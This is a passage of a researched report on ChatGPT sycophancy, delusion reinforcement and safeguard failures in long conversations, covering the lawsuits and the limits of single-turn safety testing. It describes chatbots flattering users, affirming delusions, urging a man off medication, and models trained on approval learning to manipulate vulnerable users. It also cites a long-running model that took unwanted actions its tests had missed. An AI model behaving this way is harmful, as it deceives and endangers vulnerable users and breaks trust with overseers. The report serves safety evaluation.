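HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, cannot explain either of the better-known cases. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH appeared, and Brooks's long conversation took place in May, after it had gone. OpenAI withdrew the version that users had made embarrassing but left in place one that flattered people less obviously for months.

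#### Error or intent

Lambert reports that a surprising number of well-respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. He disagrees, and writes that the people who train models' behaviour at leading companies were not thinking about how to keep users hooked.

The later reporting complicates his defence. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it. A company that compares several versions and keeps the one people return to most can select flattery without anyone intending it. In October 2025, after a safer default model had disappointed some users, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The pressure that helped HH win therefore remained after OpenAI had understood the mistake.

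OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also admitted it had not realised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In July 2025, Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

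### How users' evidence spread

News of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 spread quickly because the flattery was obvious and funny, and anyone could ask about a silly business idea and post a screenshot of the reply. News of users' delusions spread much more slowly. A man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission does not file a complaint, and the transcript may be too long for anyone else to read.

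Relatives often noticed first. *Rolling Stone* interviewed a teacher whose long-time partner had come to regard ChatGPT as a divine mentor. ChatGPT gave the partner titles such as "spiral starchild". *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT after asking it about the theory that reality is a simulation. It encouraged him to give up medication and told him he could fly if he believed completely. Torres himself eventually realised something was wrong.

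Publicity then helped other people recognise what had happened to them, as Brooks's story did for the man who now helps moderate his support group. It also brought cases to researchers such as Østergaard, who began to hear from users, relatives and journalists about episodes like the ones he had imagined. Dolan reports that monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Support groups later gave researchers hundreds of thousands of messages to study.

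By November 2025 the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. This count does not measure how common such crises are, but it was enough to show the problem was serious.

This evidence took an indirect route. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff and got mostly generic replies, while a newspaper got interviews with executives. A company that wants to learn from its users needs a way to get messages like his to someone who can act on them.

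### Who came first at each step

The table gives the earliest clear example of each step in this history.

| Failure | Predicted | Measured | Recognised as serious harm | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion reinforcement | Østergaard, 2023 | OpenAI and outside researchers, autumn 2025 | Relatives, recovered users and journalists, 2025 | OpenAI, with GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | OpenAI staff, 2020 | OpenAI and MIT, from late 2024 | Replika users and some OpenAI staff, around 2020 | OpenAI, partly in 2021 and more directly in 2025 |
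| Safeguard weakening | No clear prediction, though Bing's drift in 2023 was a warning | OpenAI and outside researchers, autumn 2025 | Adam Raine's parents, August 2025 | OpenAI, autumn 2025 |

Users and their families have the strongest claim to having found delusions first. A psychiatrist had predicted them, but nobody seems to have tested for them until people had been hurt. Anthropic's earlier test measured sycophancy, which is broader. Even here, crediting users is a little generous, because many of those affected needed someone else to point out the problem.

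Of these failures, emotional dependence is the one users and journalists have the weakest claim to have found first. OpenAI's staff argued about it years before the publicity, and the company had helped to measure it by March 2025. Users and journalists added pressure, and the shelved break reminder suggests that OpenAI's own research was not enough to make it act.

Safeguard weakening is harder to judge. OpenAI admitted the problem on the day the Raines sued. It probably knew earlier, since it seems unlikely that it discovered and understood the problem within a day, but it has not said when it found out. Microsoft had described strange and unhelpful replies from Bing, a related failure but not the same as a model no longer responding safely to a suicidal person. Still, anyone who had read Microsoft's posts had good reason to test whether safeguards still worked after the fifteenth question.

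### From seven lawsuits to eight states

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (“Remember Who Did What”), a Japanese record of corporate incidents, summarises an Associated Press report on the suits.

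Brooks was one of the plaintiffs. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* gives the ages of the people who died as 17, 23, 26 and 48, which suggests the problem isn't limited to teenagers.

The seven suits joined the Raines' case in the coordinated group in San Francisco. The court paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant.

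One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and agreed to help schedule social media posts for after his son's death. If this is true, ChatGPT was still failing badly six months after OpenAI announced its main fixes, though a single case cannot show whether such failures had become rarer.

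Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out his estate's suit, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. OpenAI had argued for dismissal because the family had already brought a similar case in state court, so the ruling does not mean the judge thought ChatGPT was to blame.

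#### The states' case

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions and suicide, giving dangerous medical advice, and using flattery and imitation of human emotion to build dependence. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns.

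The kind of lawsuit determines which of the four steps the plaintiffs have to prove. Under strict product liability, families may win by showing that the design was defective, even if OpenAI didn't know about the defect. In a negligence case, it matters whether the company should have foreseen the harm, so Krueger's tests and the system card could help the plaintiffs. The states are relying mainly on consumer protection law, where the difference between what OpenAI knew and what it told people could decide the case.

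The states have a recent model for this approach. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, Meta knew otherwise. A judge later added $567 million. Punishing a company for what it knew may lead it to investigate less. OpenAI's study of emotional reliance would then be evidence against it, while a rival that had never studied the problem could claim ignorance. Courts can reduce this risk by also asking what a careful company would have found.

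#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and called for industry-wide rules. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That average is reassuring about most teenagers, but it has little bearing on the cases in court, which mostly concern people who used ChatGPT much more or were in much greater distress than the average user.

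*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that the company will argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong protections over the past year. The evidence on pre-existing illness partly supports the argument about earlier crises. But that argument is hard to reconcile with OpenAI offering ChatGPT to everyone, including people in crisis, and it does not answer a claim that ChatGPT made the crisis worse.

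In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept that OpenAI could not have known this person's plans and still find that it could have foreseen the general kind of harm, because it is much easier to know that some users will become dangerous than to know which ones.

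At the start of December 2026, the states' cases were less than two months old, and the central question in the coordinated cases, whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, was still open.

### What the court filings have revealed

The lawsuits have so far revealed more about what happened to individual users than about what OpenAI decided. Families have published parts of conversations that nobody outside the company could otherwise have read. The most important disclosure is probably the Raines' allegation that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. Together with the *Times* account, it suggests that software was scoring such messages while no team was looking for the people who wrote them. OpenAI had not told users this in its public statements.

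Courts can also obtain conversations that belong to someone other than the plaintiff. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Court orders may be the only way to examine some cases properly, since a delusional person has no reason to donate the transcript to a researcher. They may also give a user's most private conversations to an opponent's lawyers.

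Judging by Bernard and Hendrix's account, the states seem to rely heavily on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions to learn about the company's internal decisions. OpenAI's post-mortem and the *Times* interviews remain the most detailed public accounts of the April 2025 update. That summer, Georgetown Law asked who approved the release, what score a model needed to pass, and what OpenAI's staff had written about sycophancy beforehand, and those are still good questions. The plaintiffs can demand internal documents as their cases proceed. The dated messages from the Slack channel would show whether OpenAI's testers had named the problem before the company released the update.

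## What the failures show about single-turn testing

The failures of 2025 support an argument against relying on tests that send a model one prompt at a time:

1. Before release, companies relied mainly on tests with short exchanges.
2. A model's behaviour in short exchanges does not settle how it will behave after a long history.
3. Serious harm arose after long histories.
4. So passing such tests is weak evidence that a model will behave safely in use.

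A model that passes single-turn tests may also be safe in long conversations, but the tests don't measure that.

### What a single-turn test estimates

Let f(h, x) be the chance that a model replies badly to a message x when the earlier conversation is h, and let ∅ stand for an empty history. A single-turn test estimates

R_test = average of f(∅, x) over the test's prompts.

Users face a different rate:

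R_use = average of f(h, x) over the histories and messages of real conversations.

The difference between the two rates has two parts, R_use − R_test = content gap + history gap, where

content gap = average of f(∅, x) over users' messages − average of f(∅, x) over the test's prompts,

history gap = average of f(h, x) − f(∅, x) over real conversations.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of a test's prompts, 4% of real users' messages when researchers send each one in a new chat, and 10% of those same messages when they are sent in their original conversations. Of the 9-percentage-point gap between the test and real conversations, 3 points come from the content of the messages and 6 from the conversation history. Single-turn tests could find the failures caused by content if testers wrote better prompts, but they can't find the failures that depend on history.

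The model also helps to write h, because each reply joins the history and influences what the user writes next. Two models with identical single-turn scores can therefore receive different messages. For example, a woman might mention that her sister has stopped returning her calls. One chatbot asks when they last spoke, and another suggests that the sister may be jealous. A month later, she asks the first chatbot about birthday presents and the second about cutting her sister out of a will. A test that sends both models the same prompts does not account for the second model's role in bringing about the harder question.

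Single-turn tests can also underrate a model's safety in long conversations. GPT-5.2 gave safer replies when Nicholls and colleagues supplied more of a delusional conversation. A company that used single-turn tests to choose between models could reject the one that is safer in use.

### Whether the tests were really short

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a standard test set of requests for forbidden content, on which recent models scored close to perfectly, and a newer, "highly multiturn" set. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* notes that GPT-4o scored 100% for self-harm instructions on the standard set and 73.5% on the newer one. The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts".

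That inference is plausible for the automated tests but not for all of OpenAI's testing, because its staff and outside testers also held conversations with GPT-4o. The 26.5-point drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because OpenAI designed the newer set to be harder as well as longer.

By the time GPT-5 came out, OpenAI did have multi-turn tests for self-harm, hate, violence and other forbidden content. It added delusions and emotional reliance only in October. In August, it had written that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. OpenAI knew about both subjects when it released GPT-5, but it had no release test for them in long conversations.

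The standard set had another weakness that longer conversations would not have fixed. OpenAI said that the set no longer gave a useful signal because models did so well on it. Suppose that 99% of models that are safe in use pass a test, and 97% of unsafe ones pass too. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. A company that was 50% confident in a model's safety before the test would be 50.5% confident after a pass. The pass is weak evidence, like agreement from the chatbot in the earlier calculation, which agreed with nearly every theory, true or false.

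### How much a short test predicts

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 both scored above 97% on single messages about suicide and self-harm. The gap between them was wider in multi-turn tests, and widest when Anthropic asked them to continue real conversations in which users had expressed mental health struggles and older Claude models had sometimes responded poorly. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 36% of these conversations and Opus 4.5 in 91%. Someone who saw only the single-turn scores would have thought the two models were about equally good.

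Other studies suggest that short tests carry some information. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on single requests and their scores in continuing conversations. Huang and colleagues found the same figure for 15 models when they compared opening messages with conversations of two to five turns. At that correlation, models' ranks on one test account for about half the variation in their ranks on the other (0.73 squared is 0.53). With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

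Some models ranked very differently in conversation than on single requests. In the Chinese study, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. In the other study, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to eleventh and Opus 4.6 from sixth to fourteenth, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more in later turns.

A test can also rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough. A company deciding whether to release a model therefore needs more than a rank correlation.

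A more serious objection comes from research on deliberate attacks. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, reports that Yang and colleagues found attackers could recover much of the advantage of a multi-turn attack by trying variations of a single prompt. Part of what long tests reveal may therefore come from having more attempts, as in the earlier arithmetic of repeated chances. A tester will learn more by sending five hundred versions of a prompt than by sending it once, but those versions can't replace the conversation history when the danger depends on what the user has already disclosed.

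### Whether long histories caused the harm

Most of the best-known cases, including those of Allan Brooks and Adam Raine, involved very long use. That is weaker evidence against long conversations than it seems, because they contain most of the messages. In the chat logs of 19 harmed users, half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and together these contained at most 9% of the 391,562 messages. If every message had been equally likely to do harm, at least 91% of the harm would still have occurred in the longer conversations.

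The argument against single-turn testing holds even if conversation length didn't cause the harm. If most of what vulnerable users read comes after a long history, a test without any history misses most of it. Whether those later replies are worse than the early ones is a separate question, and the answer seems to vary by model.

The objection does matter for choosing a remedy. If a chatbot would have given the same bad reply to an opening message, the testers needed different prompts, and a longer conversation would have been an inefficient way to find the problem.

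### Wrong subjects or wrong length

One reading of OpenAI's results is that its tests covered the wrong topics. ChatGPT's default model scored 27% on a mental health test in its August version and 92% in its October version. OpenAI says this test did not exist when GPT-5 launched. Once the company had measured the problem, it could largely fix it.

But the 27% score doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of length. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explained that such tests are "typically very long conversations" in which earlier models have already behaved badly. The August model may have failed because nobody had trained it for these subjects, because the earlier messages led it to respond badly, or both. Sending it only the final messages would have helped to show which. The scores also depend on the test. In November,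 OpenAI gave the same August model 68.8% for emotional reliance, up from 50.7% in October.

Other evidence for a content gap is clearer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, when replying to requests for personal advice, models affirmed what users had done 47% more than humans did. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on opening messages chosen as likely to cause trouble, and even the best model, Grok 4.7, broke at least one of their rules on 32% of them. Grok 4.1 Fast gave poor replies to delusional messages even with no conversation history. A tester with the right prompts could have found failures like these in an hour.

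Better single-turn prompts would have been less help in detecting emotional dependence and safeguards that weaken late in a conversation. The woman who stopped going to her climbing club never sent a message that would make a good test prompt. A question about tall buildings becomes alarming only when the user has just described a mission. Tests that use only malicious requests in fresh chats leave out both non-malicious content and conversation history, and adding one does not supply the other.

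### Warnings and decisions

A company can also have the right evidence and disregard it. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers thought an update felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. People inside the company had brought up emotional dependence years before. On this view, blaming the length of test conversations puts too little blame on the people who made the decisions.

The objection is largely right about the April update, and it is right about the speed of the response. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but that this work was not yet part of its release process. It released GPT-5 three months later, still without a test for emotional reliance. Testing longer conversations would not have helped if nobody had the authority to stop a launch when the model failed.

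But poor tests also make bad decisions easier. If a sycophancy test had returned a bad score before the April release, the people who wanted to go ahead would have had to argue against that score as well as the testers' unease.

### Why A/B tests missed the harm

A/B tests involve real users and conversations of any length, but they can still miss failures that single-turn tests miss, partly because severe distress is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would contain about seven of them, and the number would usually vary between two and thirteen by chance alone.

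Suppose the new version makes things worse and half as many people again show such signs. The company would expect about ten or eleven cases instead of seven, a difference that it could not distinguish from chance. For rare events, a standard estimate of the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

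| Rise in affected users | New weekly rate | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14% | About 34,000 |
| 50% | 0.105% | About 112,000 |
| 10% | 0.077% | About 2.4 million |

These numbers assume a detector that never raises a false alarm, so a real trial would need far more users.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in November 2025, writing that rare bad replies and relatively small A/B tests gave its measurements wide error bars. Even a trial with 112,000 people in each group is small for a company with 800 million weekly users. OpenAI could have run larger trials, but each would have exposed more people to a version that might be harmful.

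A larger trial could also have missed the problem if it measured only the approval rate. If each of the 10,000 users rated one reply and about half gave a thumbs up, the sampling error would be about 0.5 percentage points. If all seven people in distress switched from a thumbs up to a thumbs down, the rate would fall by only 0.07 points. They might not switch at all, since they may be delighted with the replies.

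A small trial would miss an increase in psychosis because psychosis is rare, but sycophancy is common enough for an ordinary A/B test to detect. When OpenAI tried GPT-5 on some users, it scored a random sample of replies for sycophancy. It reported that sycophancy was 69% less prevalent for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI could have detected the increase in sycophancy in its April trial if it had measured the replies as well as users' reactions.

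#### How users rate agreement

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how closely users' approval follows accuracy. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic, and compared these versions with the ordinary model. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7%.

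About 200 people then discussed contested policies with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the ordinary model and the extremely sycophantic version did not differ significantly. A company that relied on those ratings would have rejected its most accurate version and seen nothing wrong with the extremely sycophantic one, which abandoned the right answer almost every time.

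With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences. The result also shows that more flattery doesn't always increase approval, so a company could make its model somewhat less sycophantic without losing users. But it would have to measure accuracy separately, because satisfaction scores would not reflect the improvement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval can even lead a model to harm the users whose cases an average is most likely to hide. They trained a small open model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from the description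 of their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples during training improved their scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The simulated users in the experiment were designed to reward bad advice and had traits that made them easy to identify, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial products. Still, they suggest that a test that reports one average for all users can miss harm to some of them. The therapy conversations consisted of a single message and some background on the user, so a single-turn test that included such background would have caught the problem, but the standard tests left it out.

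#### When offline and online results disagree

OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Thinking with its predecessor on emotional reliance. In the offline test of hard conversations, the new model did slightly worse, scoring 78.5% to the old model's 81.2%. In early measurements on real users, it did better, with high statistical confidence.

Both results can be right, because the offline test covers long conversations that have already gone badly, while the online measurement covers typical use. A company that had to choose between them couldn't do so from the numbers alone. It would have to weigh a slightly better experience for many people against a worse one for the few in most danger.

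### What the failures mean for alignment

Researchers call a model aligned when it reliably pursues what its makers and users intend. A good single-turn score shows that a model can give the intended reply. To be reliable, it must also do so in situations the testers did not choose, including ones that its own earlier replies helped create.

Users' intentions are hard to determine in these cases. During the spiral, Brooks wanted to hear that his formula was real, but afterwards he was horrified. OpenAI did not intend to encourage delusions, but it trained its model partly on whether people liked the replies. At least three explanations could account for why the chatbots stopped behaving as intended.

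#### Shallow training

Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's output almost only in the first few tokens of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) and *TRACE* both build on this finding. A model that begins "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse because text with that opening tends to continue that way. If something gets the model past the opening without a refusal, the rest of the reply may be much the same as it would have been before safety training.

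This explains well why a model can break down partway through a reply. It less obviously explains failure at the two-hundredth message, because the safety training can take effect again in the first few tokens of every reply. To explain late failures, one must add that a long history makes a different opening likely, and that the short training examples did little to prepare the model for such histories.

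If this reading is right, better training should help a great deal. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then recover. *ShallowDefend* instead tries to use the shallowness, by training the model to commit itself early in its reply to a multi-turn attacker. The rapid improvement between versions of Claude and of GPT-5 also fits this reading, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that this kind of deeper training caused it.

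#### Conflicting goals

Companies train models to be safe, helpful, warm and well liked. These aims usually call for the same reply, but they conflict when a user wants agreement that would be bad for them. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT conflicted in this way, requiring it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. Assuming good intentions is sensible when a nurse asks a blunt clinical question, but dangerous after months of warning signs.

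Anthropic has reported a similar trade-off. When it replayed older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found in testing that this could feel excessive. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of the replayed conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm, so it was probably able to change direction, but its training probably favoured doing so more strongly in conversations about suicide than in sycophantic ones.

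The scoring can also contain a conflict. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

This reading explains why some models flatter people from the first message. It doesn't directly explain why their behavior gets worse later, since the aims conflict from the beginning. A longer history may intensify the conflict by making it clearer what the user hopes to hear.

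#### Imitation of the context

On this reading, the model continues a conversation the way it has been going. Anthropic explains its replay results by saying that Claude reads the earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a related effect, "context pollution", in which mistakes, invented facts and habits of style can spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. When the researchers replaced all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, the quality of its answers often held up, so a model may benefit little from rereading much of what it wrote.

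As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* summarizes it, the essayist nostalgebraist argues that companies never fully specified who the "assistant" is, and that the model fills in this fictional character from patterns in its training data. This could explain why a model is so easily led, since a long conversation can define a vague character. After two hundred messages of mystical talk, for example, the model could reasonably predict that the assistant will keep talking that way.

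Imitation explains late failures best, but it can't be irresistible, since Opus 4.5 usually recovered in the replayed conversations about mental health.

#### Telling the readings apart

The readings make different predictions about a bad reply late in a conversation.

| Reading | If the user's last message goes into a new chat | If careful replies replace the chatbot's earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
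| Shallow training | Safe, because training covered short exchanges | Still unsafe, because the history is still long and unusual |
| Conflicting goals | Unsafe if the message shows what the user wants to hear | Still unsafe, because the user's wishes are still clear |
| Imitation of context | Safe | Safe |

Real models will probably give mixed results. The failures on opening messages support conflicting goals as an explanation, and so does the sudden flattery of the April update, which followed a change in what OpenAI rewarded. Imitation probably then makes a bad start harder to undo, but it doesn't explain everything, because Moore and colleagues found that longer histories affected GPT-5.4 beyond making it repeat the same bad habit. Shallow training seems the weakest of the three explanations for why failures come late, though it may explain why safety training did so little to stop them.

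None of these interpretations requires the model to have a hidden goal. A chatbot that agreed with everyone and collected thumbs-up ratings was doing what its training had rewarded. That makes deception less of a concern, but it also means a company can produce this kind of misalignment by accident while using ordinary methods and getting good scores.

### Models that work alone for hours

OpenAI found a similar gap in a very different setting, with a model designed to work on difficult problems for long periods without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, retrained the model and added monitoring before letting staff use it again.

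The explanation is similar to the one for chatbots. More steps gave the model more opportunities to do something wrong, and each step could look acceptable by itself even when the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It concluded that tests should resemble real use in variety and length.

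The comparison is limited because the long-running model had a task to finish and no lonely or deluded user to please, so sycophancy had little to do with its behavior. But in all of these cases, the model's earlier output created the situation it had to deal with next, and a short test ends before that happens.

Companies have begun to acknowledge the limits of single-turn testing in their published standards. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists testing only single-turn conversations as a common flaw in research on users' wellbeing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger.

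OpenAI found the long-running model's faults while only some of its own staff had access and someone was monitoring the model. Doing the same for a chatbot would be harder. A few thousand closely watched volunteers would probably include only two or three people with signs of psychosis or mania, and the harm might take weeks to appear. To find such failures before the public does, a company therefore has to create long conversations itself or search the ones it already has.

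## How long conversations can be tested

A company needs a conversation of three hundred turns to test how its chatbot behaves in the three-hundredth. It can write the user's messages in advance (a scripted dialogue), have another language model improvise them (a simulated user), or take them from a past conversation (a replay test). It can also release the chatbot and check its conversations with real users (production monitoring).

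### One conversation tested four ways

Suppose a piano tuner asks a chatbot why three pianos on the same street have gone flat by the same amount. The chatbot says, correctly, that dry weather is the cause, but adds that the coincidence is striking. Over the next month the tuner measures every piano he can find and comes to believe that their pitches spell out a warning about the city's concert hall, and the chatbot praises his ear. In the 300th turn he asks what time the hall's stage door opens, and the chatbot tells him.

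A tester who had thought of such a case could script it in a dozen messages and send them to every model. This would catch a model that gives the opening time straight after hearing about the warning. But the scripted tuner sends the same next message whatever the model replies. Even if a model explains the weather so well that a real tuner would drop the subject, the scripted one still says that the pianos are speaking to him. The script therefore can't show whether the remark about a striking coincidence led him to believe this.

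A simulated tuner can respond to that remark. If he reaches the concert hall more often with one chatbot than with another over many conversations, the difference is probably due to the chatbots' replies. But he may get there by the eighth turn, and write in neat paragraphs, because the model playing him has instructions that describe where the story is going.

If the real tuner recovers and donates his transcript, researchers can put the first 299 turns in a new model's context and see how it answers the question about the stage door. This realistically tests whether a model can recover from a bad history. It doesn't show whether the new model would have produced such a history, because an older model made the mistakes in the transcript.

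Only monitoring could help the tuner himself, and it is also the best way to find a kind of failure that no tester has imagined. But the company has to pick him out from hundreds of millions of users, and a classifier that reads one message at a time will not flag a question about when a door opens. A better classifier will detect him only after he has already had a bad month.

| Method | Who writes the earlier turns | Do the tested model's replies change what the user says next? | Money and time | Privacy |
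|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogue | A tester writes the user's side, and the tested model replies | No | Cheap to run, but someone has to write each script | No private data needed |
| Simulated user | A second model and the tested model | Yes | Two models to run, and people to check the realism | Little risk if the characters are invented |
| Replay | A real user and usually an older model | No | Cheap to run once, slow to prepare | Researchers hold someone's private conversation |
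| Monitoring | Real users and the released model | Yes | Runs constantly, and harm may take weeks to appear | The company scans its users' conversations |

### What length and privacy cost

Long tests are expensive because the software resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds *t* tokens, then over *n* turns the model has to read about

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

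At 500 tokens a turn, this comes to about 105,000 tokens for a 20-turn conversation and about 250 million for a 1,000-turn one. The second conversation is 50 times as long but requires processing about 2,400 times as many tokens. Companies can store and reuse some of the computation, so the cost grows more slowly, but it still helps explain why researchers stop at 20 turns. Replaying only the thousandth turn takes a single request of about 500,000 tokens.

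Privacy is often a bigger obstacle to replay tests than money, because the long conversations that make the best test material are also the hardest to share. In a long enough conversation, details such as a user's job, town and sister's illness may identify them even without a name. Moore and colleagues built the replay test *DelusionEval* from the chat logs of people who had reported delusional spirals. They first removed names and other identifiers with software, and eight members of the team then read the chosen excerpts to find what the software had missed. The team kept the excerpts to 20 messages partly because it could not reliably anonymise longer ones, and it has not released the longer histories it used to study the effect of length.

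Replays can also make a new model look better than it is. In the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, 86.2% of the scored replies were delusional. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%. They expected a drop because they had chosen the conversations for their harmful replies, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply tends to be better. The original users also had ChatGPT's system prompt and perhaps its memory, which might explain some of the gap. Researchers should therefore compare a new model with a rerun of the old one rather than with the original transcripts.

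### Results from scripts and simulated users

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced *psychosis-bench*, a set of 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. In each script, the user develops a delusion about romance, their own greatness or hidden messages in ordinary events, and the conversation moves towards possible harm. The user states the belief openly in some scripts and implies it in others. A model judge scored the replies of eight models for confirming the delusion, enabling harm and directing the user to help. All eight tended to perpetuate delusions rather than challenge them. Each model answered only 192 messages, so the results are better evidence that the problem was widespread than of how the models rank.

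Spiral-Bench, by the independent researcher Sam Paech, tests chatbots with a simulated user. The open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns. The opening messages range from signs of mania to ordinary intellectual curiosity. GPT-5 grades every reply for nine behaviours, such as pushing back or claiming to be conscious. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, scored above 86 points, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

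GPT-5's high score on Spiral-Bench is somewhat suspect because GPT-5 was also the grader, but the choice of simulated user may matter more. In a 2025 blog post, Tim Hua noted that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the characters Hua had written for a similar test. Hua concluded that Claude was susceptible to the particular kind of person Kimi K2 played in Spiral-Bench. Thirty conversations with one personality can reveal a weakness, but they can't show that a model is safe with other kinds of users.

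*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 4,200 conversations, using 30 simulated characters based on features of 40 reported cases. In each 16-turn conversation, the simulated user began with casual chat, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and spent the last four turns talking about self-harm, suicide or violence. Each character had a distressed and deluded version and a version that was only distressed, both with the same opening messages. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of delusion from that of distress, which Spiral-Bench cannot do.

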